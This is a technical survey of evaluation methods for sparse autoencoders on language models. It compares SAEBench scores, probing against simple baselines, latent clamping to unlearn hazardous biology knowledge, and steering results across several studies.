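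The ReLU results also show how much a ranking can depend on training quality. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training procedure, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They attribute the earlier result to the many latents that were never active. Such latents can't absorb anything, so an SAE that leaves much of its dictionary unused can look better on this measure.

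### Larger dictionaries and different levels of sparsity

Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 generally raised loss recovered and the automated interpretability score for every design. Absorption worsened, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR worsened for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found the same split in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind with up to a million latents.

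The pig example suggests why. A small dictionary may have room for "mammal" but not for "pig", so no specific latent can absorb the general one. A larger dictionary can hold both. Its specific latents are often easier to describe and help with reconstruction, but they can also keep the general latents from firing on some examples of their concepts.

Bussmann and colleagues observed this in SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name, but its latent for female names still responded to both.

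A simpler possible explanation for the SCR results is that the test deletes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. But when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500, most designs still did worse with larger dictionaries. ReLU SAEs were an exception, with SCR scores that improved with size but remained the lowest. The researchers also kept the amount of training data fixed, so the results don't show how the larger dictionaries would compare with as much training as they needed.

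More training data can have a similar effect to a larger dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses seven of the SAEBench scores to compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data. In one comparison, five times as much randomly selected data raised loss recovered from 0.945 to 0.961 and automated interpretability from 0.692 to 0.717. But the score for avoiding absorption fell from 0.886 to 0.862, and SCR from 0.229 to 0.200. These differences are small, and L0 also changed slightly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

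No single L0 was best on every measure either. Lower values often made latents easier to describe, while higher values improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP and reduced absorption. SCR scores peaked at a lower L0 than TPP scores, even though both measures delete latents to test whether concepts are separate. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a very low L0 forces several concepts into one latent, which would lower TPP scores, but this doesn't explain the SCR result. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and recommend comparing designs at several values, since a design can otherwise appear to improve a score just by changing L0.

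### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the measures into a single score because users have different priorities, the measures differ in scale and noise, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

At an L0 of 40, whether BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAEs score better overall depends on how we weight and scale the measures. If we average explained variance with 1 minus the absorption rate, BatchTopK scores (0.72 + 0.51)/2 = 0.615 and Matryoshka scores (0.70 + 0.95)/2 = 0.825. BatchTopK would win only if explained variance had more than about 96% of the weight. But if we first rescale each measure so that the better design scores 1 and the worse one scores 0, BatchTopK wins if explained variance has more than half the weight. Neither scale is obviously right, because nobody has established how much a point of explained variance is worth compared with a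 point of absorption.

Researchers can still choose an SAE for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to delete a concept has good reason to care more about absorption than about 2 points of explained variance. The SAE with the highest loss recovered might be preferable for replacing a layer's activations without disturbing the model.

### Few labelled concepts and two models

Probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and absorption all require concepts that people have labelled in advance. The absorption score covers only 26 concepts, one for each possible first letter, and the probing tasks cover 35 categories, while the largest SAEs have about 65,000 latents. An SAE design could therefore do well on the labelled concepts and poorly on the rest. A later version of the probing test has 113 tasks, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports it alongside RAVEL.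 Automated interpretability and reconstruction don't require labelled concepts. However, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that numerical scores may miss what researchers learn from inspecting latents by hand.

The results also depend on the language model. Reconstruction showed similar trends on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, but trends in probing, absorption, SCR and TPP differed substantially. The SCR advantage of Matryoshka SAEs, for example, was absent on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions and spelling less clearly, leaving less for an SAE to separate. If so, these measures partly reflect the language model's ability and would be more informative on larger models. But the benchmark covers only two models, so the advantage may be specific to Gemma-2-2B. Even on that model, it was clearest at 65,000 latents and sometimes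 disappeared in smaller dictionaries.

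## Probing and unlearning against simpler methods

SAEBench mostly compared SAEs with one another. That can show which SAE is best, but not whether it is worth using. Suppose three SAEs have explained variances of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and spam detectors built on their latents are right 84%, 87% and 90% of the time. Explained variance ranks the SAEs in the same order as detector accuracy (ρ = 1). But if an ordinary classifier working directly on the network's activations is right 95% of the time, someone who needs a spam detector has no reason to choose any of the SAEs.

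How useful SAEs look also depends on what they are compared with. In SAEBench's probing test, single latents detected labelled concepts much better than single entries of the activation vector, which reached an accuracy of only 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. But an ordinary classifier can use all the entries at once, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

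### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes against stronger alternatives. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The probes answered using the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of the text.

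Five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression (a linear classifier), logistic regression on the leading PCA directions, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes were k-sparse, as in SAEBench, but used 16 or 128 latents. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents each.

The score was the AUC, which is the probability that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

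For each dataset, the researchers chose the probe with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC estimates how much someone would gain from having SAEs available, without the error of choosing probes by their test results. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

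Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has less room to fit noise. They tried four such conditions:

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Average benefit of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | baselines with and without SAE probes | none |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | baselines with and without SAE probes | none |
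| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | none |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | one SAE probe against logistic regression | none, and often worse |

The selection procedure had a weakness when data were very scarce, because several probes often had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke these ties in favor of SAEs. But this can't explain the results for label noise and covariate shift, which involved no selection. SAE probes also didn't improve on the baselines in the first three conditions on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

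An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological weapons. Its probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the baselines access to the whole text, using a probe that learns how much weight to put on each token, the share fell to 8.7%. These percentages are imprecise, since they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60. Still, much of the apparent advantage seems to have come from giving the SAE probes access to more of the text than the baselines had.

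The study also tested whether better reconstruction leads to better probes. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

Less sparse SAEs (those with a higher L0) gave better probes, although researchers usually count sparsity in an SAE's favor. Dictionary size hardly mattered. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a similar pattern in spam detection. An SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408, though this comparison can't separate the effects of size and sparsity.

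SAEs did somewhat better at finding errors in the data. One latent, active on ungrammatical sentences, often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgments. A vote among three language models went against 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression led the researchers to the same kind of errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

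Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve only slightly on ordinary probes, because those probes learn from labels which direction to use.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied one task in more depth in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise when a user is asking for help with something harmful.

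To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text meant to trick a model into complying, such as an instruction to play a character. They also turned some harmful prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them out of distribution on another 3,850, which used different source datasets, jailbreaks and harmless requests.

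The team expected SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations can pick up accidental patterns in the training data, while a few well-chosen latents might capture only the relevant concepts.

Instead, the linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and at least 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The original SAEs had not been trained on real chats, but further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

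The SAEs did help the linear probe by exposing a flaw in the dataset. While inspecting latents, the researchers noticed that one for question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them and generalised less well. However, an SAE may not be necessary to find such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in one of their datasets by inspecting latents, then reached the same conclusion from the tokens on which a linear probe scored highest.

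### Clamping biology latents

Unlearning should remove specific knowledge and leave the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this with WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, since a correct answer in one order could be a guess.

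To find the relevant latents, they measured how often each one was active on biology papers and on Wikipedia text. They discarded latents that were active too often on Wikipedia (on more than 1% of tokens, for example) and kept those most often active on the biology papers. Whenever a chosen latent became active, they replaced its activation f with a fixed negative value:

f′ = −c if f > 0, and f′ = 0 otherwise

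They first tested this on a latent for evolution and natural selection, using a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The latent's highest activation on biology text was about 11. Setting it to 0 had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting it to about −20 made the model give a wrong answer with equal confidence. Clamping to a negative value therefore removes the latent's contribution and also pushes the activations strongly in the opposite direction.

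Farrell and colleagues compared the method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes some of the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while trying to preserve them on ordinary text. In gemma-2-2b-it, clamping 10 to 20 latents could remove about as much knowledge as RMU. But clamping did more damage to the model's answers on history, geography, computer science and human aging, four unrelated subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

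Clamping did seem to cause less damage on another measure, the model's loss on ordinary web text, so which method has worse side effects depends on the measure. The researchers still concluded that SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve before clamping could compete.

They also tested whether the directions of the biology latents mattered, or only the timing of their activation. They used the same latents to decide when to intervene but pushed the activations along random directions. This made unlearning much weaker on gemma-2-2b-it, but not on the older gemma-2b-it. On the older model, the latents may have mainly detected biology text, and any large disturbance may have been enough to spoil the answer.

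### SAEBench's unlearning score

SAEBench turned this procedure into a score for comparing SAEs. For each SAE, Karvonen and colleagues try 16 settings: two limits on how often a latent may be active on Wikipedia text, two numbers of latents (10 and 20), and four clamping strengths. They discard any setting that lowers accuracy on the MMLU questions to 0.99 or less, then take the remaining setting with the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy. If one setting lowered WMDP-bio accuracy to 0.60 and kept MMLU accuracy at 0.995, while another lowered WMDP-bio accuracy to 0.35 and MMLU accuracy to 0.98, only the first would count.

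The limit on MMLU is strict. Farrell and colleagues had 300 suitable questions for gemma-2-2b-it, and with that many, a third mistake would rule out a setting. A single MMLU answer could therefore give two SAEs quite different unlearning scores.

ReLU SAEs, which recovered the least loss in the benchmark, performed about as well at unlearning as the newer designs. The layer mattered more than the design, with unlearning working best in earlier layers and scoring close to zero in the latest layers tested, regardless of dictionary size. Probing scores improved in later layers, so even two measures of usefulness can favor different SAEs. A plausible reason for the difference between layers is that a late layer still contains information about the topic, but the model has already computed the answer by then.

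Karvonen and colleagues could use only one test set because unlearning can be measured only if the model already has the knowledge, and Gemma-2-2B did poorly on most of the alternatives. Its chat version, gemma-2-2b-it, passes the 24-order check on 522 of the 1,273 biology questions, but only 275 of the 1,987 questions in WMDP's cybersecurity part. The score therefore reflects how well an SAE handles a single topic.

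### Why good scores do not ensure success

An SAE splits the activations a into a reconstruction â and a remainder r. A linear probe with weights w then computes

w · a = w · â + w · r

Explained variance measures only the size of r. If w · r differs between harmful and harmless prompts, even a small remainder can contain information that the probe needs. Smith and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the reconstructions, using all the latents at once. These are the losses in AUC compared with a probe on the original activations:

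| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The remainder hardly mattered on familiar prompts, so a test on those alone would have missed almost all of its effect. On unfamiliar prompts, the original SAE's loss was about 27 times larger, and the probability of rating a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from at most 0.1% to about 5%.

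Concepts can also be spread over many latents. On almost all of the 113 datasets, probes improved as they used more latents. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would give a poor sparse probe. Alternatively, their SAEs may have lacked the right latents, or may have had equally good latents for misleading patterns. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

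Spreading is a problem for unlearning too. If several latents contribute to an answer, setting one to zero leaves the others in place. That may be why Farrell and colleagues had to set latents to negative values.

Latents also may not be active on exactly the inputs their descriptions suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for living rooms that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. Its description would look excellent in an English test, but on French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent was not active at all on the French phrase.

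A useful latent can also have a bad description. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone choosing latents by their descriptions would have missed it.

Clamping is especially sensitive to even weak activations on unrelated text. With c = 20, it changes an activation of 10 on a biology question by 30 and a stray activation of 0.5 on a history question by 20.5. The stray activation is 20 times weaker but changes about two thirds as much. Descriptions usually rely heavily on the passages that activate a latent most, so an accurate description can still reveal little about these side effects.

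### Better probes and conditional unlearning

Some later studies report better results for SAEs or related methods. Kantamneni and colleagues discuss one by Gallifant and others (2025), who beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets by using the whole SAE dictionary, combining latents across tokens and recording only whether each latent was active. But the ordinary probes were given only one token, and when Kantamneni and colleagues tried recording only whether latents were active, it did not help significantly.

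*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) computes the coefficients by searching for the best sparse combination of concepts separately for each input, whereas an SAE's encoder calculates them in one step. On eight of the probing datasets, with Gemma-2-2B, this method scored an average of 1.2 percentage points higher than a TopK SAE and 0.2 points higher than probes on raw activations. This suggests that the encoder causes part of the SAE's disadvantage, but the gain over ordinary probes is small, and the method scored lower than they did on two datasets.

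The improvement in unlearning was much larger. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which first decides whether an input as a whole is about the forbidden topic. It calculates

ρ(x) = tokens with at least one chosen latent active / all tokens in x

and intervenes only if ρ(x) exceeds a threshold. In the main experiment, the threshold was the value that 95% of ordinary passages stay below. If it were 0.2, a history question with stray activations on 3 of its 100 tokens would pass through unchanged. A biology question with 60 such tokens would trigger the intervention, which sets every chosen latent to −c on every token. DSG therefore intervenes on fewer inputs than Farrell and colleagues' method, but more forcefully.

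These are the results on gemma-2-2b-it, in percent, for questions that the original model answered correctly in every order:

| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy (lower is better) | MMLU accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping by Farrell and colleagues | 59.22 | 99.03 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 99.47 |
| DSG | 29.64 | 99.34 |

DSG brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. Muhamed and colleagues also chose latents by their average squared activation instead of how often they were active. With the older form of clamping, this selection method lowered WMDP-bio accuracy by about 8% on average. But strong clamping still damaged MMLU accuracy unless the intervention first checked the whole input.

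DSG differed from the earlier clamping method mainly in how it used the SAE. Both studies used Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 3, though the one in DSG's main experiment had a higher L0 (142 instead of 59). Muhamed and colleagues also tested DSG on an SAE with an L0 of 59, choosing 20 latents only by searching their descriptions for "Biology". This version still beat both RMU and the earlier clamping method, although the researchers picked its threshold after trying several. Readable descriptions were useful here because the method no longer needed each latent to classify every token correctly. Reconstruction and interpretability scores cannot predict this improvement because they depend on the SAE and not on how someone uses it.

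DSG also did well when the forbidden and permitted material were closely related. On a model that had learned the Harry Potter books, it reduced the score for knowledge of the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score on fan-written articles rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. It removed exact wording less completely, reducing the score for verbatim recall on news articles only from 21.2 to 11.8.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also reports success with conditional clamping. The researchers chose latents by contrasting dangerous biology with safe biology, while their RMU models were trained to preserve Wikipedia text. They acknowledge that this probably gave their method a slight advantage on related subjects such as human aging. They also note that anyone with access to the model's weights can switch the clamping off.

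*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the SAE only as a detector. Its method, ARIA, summarises how often and how strongly each latent is active and passes the results to a linear classifier trained on examples of forbidden and permitted material. If the classifier detects the forbidden topic, the model answers "I don't know". Otherwise it runs unchanged. On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, ARIA reduced accuracy more than the fine-tuning methods did, and it kept MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. Part of the larger drop on WMDP may arise because a refusal is always marked wrong, while a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time.

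Li, Duan and colleagues proved that, if the intervention itself leaks nothing, two error rates limit how badly ARIA can do:

expected leakage ≤ share of forbidden inputs missed × largest possible leakage

expected damage ≤ share of permitted inputs flagged × largest possible damage

Unlearning in this form is a probing task, so the obvious baseline is a linear probe on the raw activations that triggers the same refusal. The main comparisons for DSG and ARIA are instead with methods that change the model's weights, though DSG's also include the earlier form of clamping. These comparisons support checking the input before intervening, but they don't show that the check requires an SAE.

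## Interpretability scores against steering

The probing and unlearning studies mostly compared SAEs with simpler methods, so they leave open whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this for steering, which changes a model's output by pushing its activations along a chosen direction. They ranked 90 SAEs by their automated interpretability scores and by how well their latents steered the model. The two rankings agreed somewhat more often than they would by chance.

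### Steering with single latents

The SAEs covered three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six levels of sparsity (L0 from about 50 to 820). Each SAE had about 16,000 latents. Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 latents per SAE with SAEBench's yes-or-no test, drew 100 of them at random and used the average score of those 100 as the SAE's interpretability score.

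They then steered the model with each of the 100 latents by replacing the activations a with

a′ = a + αmv

Here v is the latent's direction, m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its highest activation, and α sets the strength. The model answered ten ordinary instructions while they did this. They used five of the answers to choose α from six values and the other five to measure the result. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the latent's concept (C), for staying relevant to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

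3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while a fluent, relevant answer that doesn't express the concept scores 0. The average over all latents was only 0.133 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.142 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.171 for Qwen-2.5-3B. If every successful answer scored 1.5 and all others 0, an average of 0.133 would mean about one success in eleven answers.

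This scoring procedure comes from *AxBench* by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), which compared SAEs with other ways of steering. Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than even a simple baseline that subtracts the average activations on other texts from the average on texts about the concept and steers along the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore compared SAEs only with each other, on a task for which better methods exist.

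### How often the rankings agree

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. If we ignore ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE also scored higher on steering in about 65% of the 4,005 possible pairs, where chance would give 50%. The interval corresponds to 58% to 71%.

Two thirds of these pairs compare SAEs for different language models, but someone steering a particular model only has to choose among SAEs for that model. The association also appears within each model, with a tau of 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

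It depends more on sparsity:

| L0 (approximate) | Tau | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 48% |

Each row is based on only 15 SAEs, five for each language model. The reversal at an L0 of 520 could be due to chance (p = 0.28), but the decline from 50 to 520 is probably real because their intervals barely overlap.

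In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave different intervals for these groups. The one for an L0 of 50 ran from −0.37 to 0.37, which doesn't include the estimate of 0.54. They had calculated it by repeatedly shuffling the steering scores among the SAEs, which gives the values of tau to expect if the two scores were unrelated. This interval helps judge whether 0.54 could be a coincidence, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the estimate. The table's intervals measure that uncertainty because they come from recalculating tau on random resamples of the SAEs.

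Sparsity may also produce part of the overall association. Averaged over the six rows, tau is 0.17 (interval −0.03 to 0.36), a little over half the value for all SAEs. Sparser SAEs tend to have latents that are easier to describe, but they reconstruct activations less accurately. Among the 90 SAEs, explained variance had a tau of −0.41 with interpretability and −0.20 with steering, so SAEs that reconstructed activations better tended to score worse on both. If a low L0 improves both scores, they will partly agree even if making latents more interpretable does not improve steering.

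### What activates a latent and what it changes

The automated interpretability score depends only on an SAE's encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Steering uses the latent's decoder direction v. If we replaced v with a random direction, the latent would be active on the same passages and its score would not change, but steering with it would have a different effect.

Wang and colleagues give examples of latents whose two scores diverge. One latent in Gemma-2-2B, which responds to the symbol pi in mathematical expressions, had a perfect interpretability score of 1.00 but a steering score of 0. When they amplified it after the words "I heard that", the model continued with a remark about people living with their own thoughts. A latent in Qwen-2.5-3B, described as "numerical values related to comparisons", had an interpretability score of only 0.50 but a steering score of 1.02.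 Amplifying it produced a string of measurements in feet, metres and miles.

A less convincing example is a latent in Gemma-2-2B with an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". The sample text, about a shop that plans to open a branch, contains such words, but so does nearly any English text. The steering score doesn't subtract the score an unsteered answer would get, so a vague description can make a latent look good at steering.

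Wrong descriptions, by contrast, make the two scores agree more. The judge assesses the steered answers against the same description that the interpretability score tests, so if the description is wrong, both scores will tend to be low. The tau of 0.298 therefore partly reflects the quality of the descriptions, as well as any real link between what activates a latent and what it does.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. They scored each latent on both and found that few scored high on both. The output score measures how far amplifying a latent raises the rank and probability of the tokens that its direction most directly promotes. After they discarded latents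 with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn directions from labelled examples.

Latents with different descriptions can also have nearly the same effect. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", so a person reading the two descriptions would expect the latents to do different things. In a sample of text they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean identical directions). Adding either direction to the activations raised the model's score for the test token "aim" by about 0.6, and the two effects on the model's outputs as a whole were almost parallel.

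### Selecting latents by their effect

Most latents steer poorly, so an average over 100 of them may say little about the few that someone would actually use. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a quick way to find good ones. They amplified each latent tenfold after the neutral words "From my experience," and measured the change in the model's confidence about the next token:

ΔC = log(highest probability before) − log(highest probability after)

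If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is −1.1, and if it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, ΔC is 1.4. The method treats a latent as a candidate if the change is large in either direction. It ignores the latent's description and doesn't check which token became more likely.

These are the average steering scores for latents chosen in different ways:

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
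|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| The 10% with the highest interpretability scores | 0.087 | 0.189 | 0.115 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their method improves steering by an average of 52.52% over the output score. This figure matches the average percentage-point difference between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. The relative improvements calculated from the scores in the table are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%. The output score outperformed their method for three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, most clearly for Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B (0.389 against 0.143).

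Part of the gain over unselected latents may come from choosing the best of several results. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several sets of latents with large changes in confidence, some with only one latent, tested them for steering and kept the best set. This raises the score even if the ranking is useless. For example, if one latent in eleven scored 1.5 and the others 0, the average would be 0.14, but the better of two latents picked at random would score 0.26 on average.

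After the selection, tau between interpretability and steering fell to 0.082 (interval −0.056 to 0.224), so the two scores ranked about 54% of pairs in the same order. The 2025 version gives −0.069, but that is the correlation between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from selection. Using percentage gain pushes the correlation down, because the more interpretable SAEs tended to steer well already, and an SAE that starts with a higher steering score needs a larger increase to reach the same percentage.

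Selection can weaken a correlation by making the SAEs more alike. Suppose the SAEs differed only in the share of their latents that steer well, which ranged from 5% to 20%. If we kept only those latents, every SAE would have the same steering score, and there would be no differences left for interpretability to predict.

The published averages don't fit this explanation. Across the 15 combinations of model and design, the averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 before the selection and from 0.14 to 0.52 afterwards, so the SAEs became less alike. But some of the wider spread may be noise, because an average over four latents has five times the standard error of an average over 100. Noise in the steering scores lowers tau.

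Each SAE also kept the same interpretability score, an average over all 100 latents, including those that the selection had discarded. The near-zero tau therefore shows that an SAE's average interpretability doesn't predict how well its most influential latents steer, but not whether interpretability matters among those latents. The second row of the table is more direct evidence on single latents. Choosing the most interpretable tenth made steering worse on both Gemma models and only slightly better on Qwen.

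### Interpretability scores that disagree

The automated interpretability score has alternatives that also try to measure interpretability. They too test what activates a latent, so there is no particular reason to expect them to predict steering better. But each detects problems that the usual score can miss, and they don't always rank SAEs in the same order.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested whether a latent responds to all the text that fits its description. The usual test mixes passages that activate the latent with random passages, and only the first group is expected to match the description. A latent that responds to only half of all harmful requests can therefore get a perfect score as a "harmful requests" latent, because the requests it misses rarely appear among the random passages.

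Tian and colleagues showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They didn't give the model a description of the latent, so a bad description couldn't affect the result. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, the correlation between sensitivity and automated interpretability was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

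Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain why they failed to activate the latents. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples. However, Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four fifths of this SAE's latents, mostly because they were too rare or needed more context than a short excerpt provides, so it is unknown how common low sensitivity is among those latents.

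*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses no judging model. It contains 5,000 pairs of stories with opposite content, such as one about an extremely powerful computer and one about a device that can't compute anything. For each pair, it averages every latent's activation over each story, giving two lists of numbers, V₁ and V₂. The contrastive score is the largest entry of |V₁ − V₂|, which shows how strongly the most responsive latent distinguishes the stories. A second score measures how far the latents' response to a subject departs from their average response across all stories. The benchmark tests whether latents react to a controlled change in meaning, without requiring a description of each latent's concept. But because the contrastive score uses only the largest entry, one very responsive latent can determine the score for thousands of latents.

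The sum of the two scores put 70.1% of pairs of SAEs in the same order as SAEBench's automated interpretability score. Gulko and colleagues raised this to 77.3% by subtracting a term for sparsity, whose weight they chose to maximise the agreement. Even after this tuning, two scores meant to measure the same property disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs. Interpretability and steering disagreed on about a third of the pairs in the study by Wang and colleagues, which used different SAEs.

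For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) replaced automatic descriptions with labels that people had already attached to photographs. It first matched each label, such as a bird's spotted breast, to a group of up to three latents that were active on photographs with that label. A latent can match a label for the wrong reason, for example by responding to a background that often appears behind spotted birds.

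They therefore used an image editor to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents changed too. Their score is the net share of image pairs in which the latents for the new attribute switched on, plus the net share in which those for the old attribute switched off. If these were 0.6 and 0.5, the score would be 1.1 out of a possible 2. Unlike several older scores, it clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones.

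The matching and editing scores sometimes disagreed. For TopK SAEs on bird photographs, the match with human labels improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 latents, but the editing score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On photographs of everyday scenes, where the edits removed whole objects, the correlation between the two scores across SAEs was close to zero or negative, depending on how Klotz and colleagues matched the latents.

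Someone who used these scores to choose a dictionary size would get conflicting advice:

| Score | Dictionary sizes compared | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability (Karvonen and colleagues) | 4,000 to 65,000 | generally rises |
| CE-Bench (Gulko and colleagues) | 4,000 to 65,000 | rises |
| Sensitivity (Tian and colleagues) | 65,000 to 1 million | falls from about 0.93 to 0.86 |
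| Response to edited images (Klotz and colleagues) | 128 to 4,096 | often rises, then falls |

The image SAEs are much smaller than the others, so the last row isn't directly comparable. But Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity fell as SAEs from SAEBench's own collection grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, in all seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption would produce this pattern, because a "mammal" latent that stays inactive on pigs has low sensitivity.

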